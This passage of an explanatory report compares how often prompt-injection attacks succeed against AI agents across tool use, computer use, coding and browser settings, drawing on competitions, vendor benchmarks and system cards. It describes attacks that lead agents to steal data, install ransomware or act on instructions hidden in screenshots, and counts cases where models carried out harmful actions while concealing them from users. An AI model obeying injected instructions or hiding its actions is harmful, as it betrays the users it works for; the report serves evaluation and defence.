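Neither defence clearly reduced attack success on any model, and Progent also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness scores. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only change in attack success too large to put down to chance. The researchers warn that a spending limit cut short the runs behind Sonnet's low score in the main benchmark, so its low starting point here may not reflect real resistance.

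The researchers acknowledge that this was not a test of CaMeL itself, because the simplified version lacks the separation that provides the guarantee. But it does show how much a policy depends on the tools it governs. A rule that lets an email agent read messages but not send them blocks a clear class of attacks. A coding agent, however, has to edit files to do its job, and many of the attacks also consist of editing files. To tell legitimate edits from malicious ones, a policy would have to specify, for each new task, which files the agent may change and how.

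#### Differences in software that look like protection

Moving an agent to new software can also make it look safer, even when nobody has added a defence. The researchers took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded with the original agent software and replayed them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. The researchers did not report rerunning the attacks in the original software, so some of the drop may be due to luck in the original runs. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the new products either, so the drop does not show how well those products would resist adapted attacks.

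#### Asking the user

An agent that can't fix its plan in advance could ask the user before taking a sensitive step. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo doesn't allow for because it expects the agent to act immediately. They suggest training models to ask deliberately. If the surrounding software forces the agent to ask, this can protect the user even when the model doesn't detect an attack, but only if the user reads each request carefully. An agent that asks too often also saves its user little work.

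## Do a model's robustness scores in one setting predict its scores in another?

A model's robustness scores in one setting only roughly predict its scores in another. A model that resists injections far better than another in one setting usually does so in other settings too. But models with similar scores can rank in a different order in a new setting, and the attack success rate itself can be several times higher or lower. A company can use published scores to rule out weak models, but not to predict how often attacks will succeed on its own agent.

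### Three kinds of agent in one competition

In the 2026 competition, one pool of participants attacked the same models in three settings. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts succeeded on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents.

The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.2 points either side of these figures, but they reflect the number of attempts, not scenarios. Only eight scenarios involved computer use, and a different eight could easily have changed the order. Three models also weren't tested on those scenarios because they can't process images. Two of those models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, were fairly easy to attack, so their absence probably makes computer use look safer than it was.

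Some models did not follow the averages. The success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.9% in tool use to 16.2% in computer use, and the rate on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Both nearly doubled, while the average across models fell by about a third. (Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but their own figures for Gemini contradict this.)

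Gemini was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus in both tool use and computer use. The tool-use scores alone would have correctly predicted which model was safer for computer use, but would have underestimated the risk of both by almost half. The figures for Opus are less certain because only about 60 attacks succeeded against it across all three settings.

Each model's overall rate was lower than its rate in either tool use or computer use, so coding must have been the safest setting for both models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may resemble the material developers use in safety training. The attackers' goals in those scenarios may also have been harder to achieve.

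### Developers' tests of newer models

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's February 2026 report on its safety testing, shows an especially large difference between settings. According to VentureBeat, no attack worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with step-by-step reasoning turned on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With added safeguards, the success rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

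The injected texts probably differed between the two settings because Anthropic used adaptive attackers in these tests, although VentureBeat describes this as the same attack in two places. There may also have been as few as 14 computer-use scenarios, since the two figures for 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14. If so, the safeguards protected the agent in only three more scenarios.

Later Claude models resisted prompt injection much better during computer use. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts succeeded about 0.4% of the time against that model, compared with 12.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports large gains in robustness for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports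 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

According to figures Schneier quotes, attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The browser result, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, may not be much better. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a sample of 129 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

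Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The card also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims only that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

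OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also vary by setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked, but that attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a third-party summary, gives the model a perfect score on injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on injections in search results and function calls. If the scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 9% of the injections in search results and function calls succeeded. Tabbit marks the figures as unverified.

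For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports much greater robustness to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol had. That isn't evidence about injections.

### A vendor's benchmark

The most recent comparison of models from different developers is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits if companies worry about these attacks. It also advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider.

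PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The agents do long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Each model ran at a medium effort setting, and the scores are for five attempts. The table shows nine of the 22 models.

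| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Most differences between adjacent models at the top of the leaderboard are within the margin of error, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far larger. The leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

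A developer's past record seems to be a poor guide to how robust its newer models will be. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in the 2026 competition, while the two Gemini 4 models have the lowest attack success rates here. Newer versions aren't always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was considerably more vulnerable than Kimi K3. Grok's rate, however, fell from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7.

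### Rankings and levels of risk

Several models now have results from at least two settings. The table below includes coding results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 from Digital Applied (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system card. Figures are comparable only within a column, and only between neighbouring models given the same tests.

| Model | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
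| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tool use, 8.9% of attempts | Computer use, 16.2% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool use, 0.6% of attempts | Computer use, 1.1% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 0% with 200 attempts | Computer use, 78.6% with 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 2.09% (200 attempts per scenario) | Gray Swan benchmark, 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 0.41% (200 attempts per scenario) | Gray Swan benchmark, 2.8% within 15 attempts |
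| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 2.0% within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 10.0% with 5 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 20.0% within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 33.3% with 5 attempts |

The table has three pairs of models that faced the same two tests: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each pair, the same model did better on both tests. This is only weak evidence that scores in one setting predict scores in another, because all three pairs would agree one time in eight even if the order in the second setting were random.

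The size of the gap was less stable. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but about three times as vulnerable on FrontierBreach. Opus 5's attack success rate was five times as high on FrontierBreach as on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though attackers had a third as many attempts.

These two models are also the only ones that certainly appear in both benchmarks' published figures, which is too few to calculate a rank correlation. Meta's Muse Spark may be a third, but the two tests may have used different versions. It did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark (16.5%), while version 1.1 did slightly worse on FrontierBreach (38.6%). The difference on FrontierBreach is within the margin of error.

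Yin and colleagues tested their attacker against six new models in three kinds of task, so we can calculate the rank correlation between settings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order in both settings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Pair of settings | Rank correlation (six models) |
|---|---|
| GitHub and daily life | 0.90 |
| Daily life and shopping | 0.66 |
| GitHub and shopping | 0.64 |

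With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and only the first does. All three settings also come from one benchmark, and the models' ranking might change more between settings such as coding and computer use.

Two of those models, GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, both had an attack success rate of 80.0% on the GitHub tasks. On the shopping tasks, the rate was 15.0% for GPT-6-Luna and 82.8% for the Qwen model. A shop that had seen only the GitHub results would have thought the two models equally risky. The attacker had trained only on GitHub tasks, so it may have learned tricks against GPT-6-Luna that didn't work on shopping tasks.

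Rankings of one developer's models can also change from one setting to another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

A clearer reversal appears in how often Claude models refuse harmful requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 5 refused least often of four models in coding (83.6%) and most often in computer use (93.75%). Refusing a malicious user is a different skill from resisting an injection, but the result is a reason not to assume that safety training carries over between settings equally well for every model.

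### Why a low score may not carry over

#### Familiar attacks

A model can score well because its developer trained it on similar attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so the 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct attacks may be a poor guide to how well the model resists attackers who use different methods. After the 2026 competition, the organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. If developers train on these, later scores on similar attacks will overstate how well the models resist new ones. PromptArmor argues that many benchmarks use old attacks that no longer work on leading models. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but Opus 5's higher rate on FrontierBreach is consistent with it.

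A very low score can also go out of date when the test changes. Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in coding in February 2026, while the newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in June. The newer model may have been less robust, or the attacks may have improved. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that several results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updated the tests.

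#### Number of attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model in another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In the 2026 competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, partly because the competition counted all the participants' failed experiments.

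As in CAISI's tests, repeated attempts helped less than they would have if every case were equally easy to attack. Equal difficulty would have put the figure for a hundred attempts above 99%. This makes it hard to convert a score for one number of attempts into a score for another.

#### What counts as success

Most attacks in the competition counted as successful only if the model carried out a harmful action and its reply concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met the criteria in only 23.7% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

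The 2% figure is the relevant one for an agent that runs overnight with nobody reading its replies. By that measure, Gemini is about 8 times as vulnerable as Opus, instead of 17 times. An attack that the user notices can still do damage, especially if the agent has already sent money or deleted files.

Scores also depend on the attacker's goals. The competition's harmful actions were all related to what the agent was already doing, so a model may look safer in a benchmark where the attacker's goals are unrelated to the agent's task or more complicated.

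#### New kinds of input and different safeguards

A coding agent mostly reads text, while a computer-use agent also reads screenshots, where an attacker can put instructions in an advert or a sidebar. Training on injected text may not fully protect a model against instructions in an image. This could help explain the results for Opus 4.6, but its two tests also differed in other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of images.

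Safeguards outside the model can change a score just as much. Anthropic reports that in a test of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A company that uses the same model in its own browser agent can't count on the lower rate unless it has equivalent safeguards.

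Some scores combine two models. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, and the injection tests in the Fable 5.1 card include these fallbacks. The filters are most likely to block work related to cybersecurity or biology, so a security company might get far more of its answers from Opus 4.8 than the test did. Its risk would then differ from the tested risk, even though it uses the same product.

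### What a test needs before its result applies elsewhere

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to read referral letters from an inbox and book appointments through a web page. Published scores could help the clinic choose two or three models to try. To estimate its own risk, the clinic would need to test each model with the system prompt, tools, effort setting and safeguards it plans to use, including any fallback to another model.

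The test should put injections wherever an outsider could write, which here means the letters, their attachments and possibly the booking page. It should cover the outcomes the clinic fears most, such as leaking a patient's records or cancelling someone else's appointment. The testers should first check that the agent can carry out each of these actions when its own user asks.

Some of the attacks should be new and come from people or programs that can study this agent and revise their attempts. Replaying known attacks is still useful for spotting an obviously weak model. The clinic should also measure how many legitimate bookings the agent completes.

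Attack success rates for one attempt and for many attempts measure different risks. An attacker who sends one letter to a thousand clinics gets a single try at each, while someone determined to reach one patient's records can keep writing to the same clinic. Testers should report both rates for each of the attacker's goals, because the average across goals can be low even when attacks aimed at one of them nearly always succeed.

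A good result shows less when the test has few scenarios. If no attack succeeds in 14 independent scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 19%. The same result across the 129 browser scenarios would lower that limit to 2.3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like those tested.

If the clinic wants to rely on someone else's benchmark, it could run several models on both that benchmark and its own test. If the models rank in a similar order and have similar rates on both, the benchmark is probably a reasonable guide for choosing between further models. The clinic should still repeat its own test whenever the model or the software around it changes, because even a small version change can affect the results, as it did for Kimi K3.
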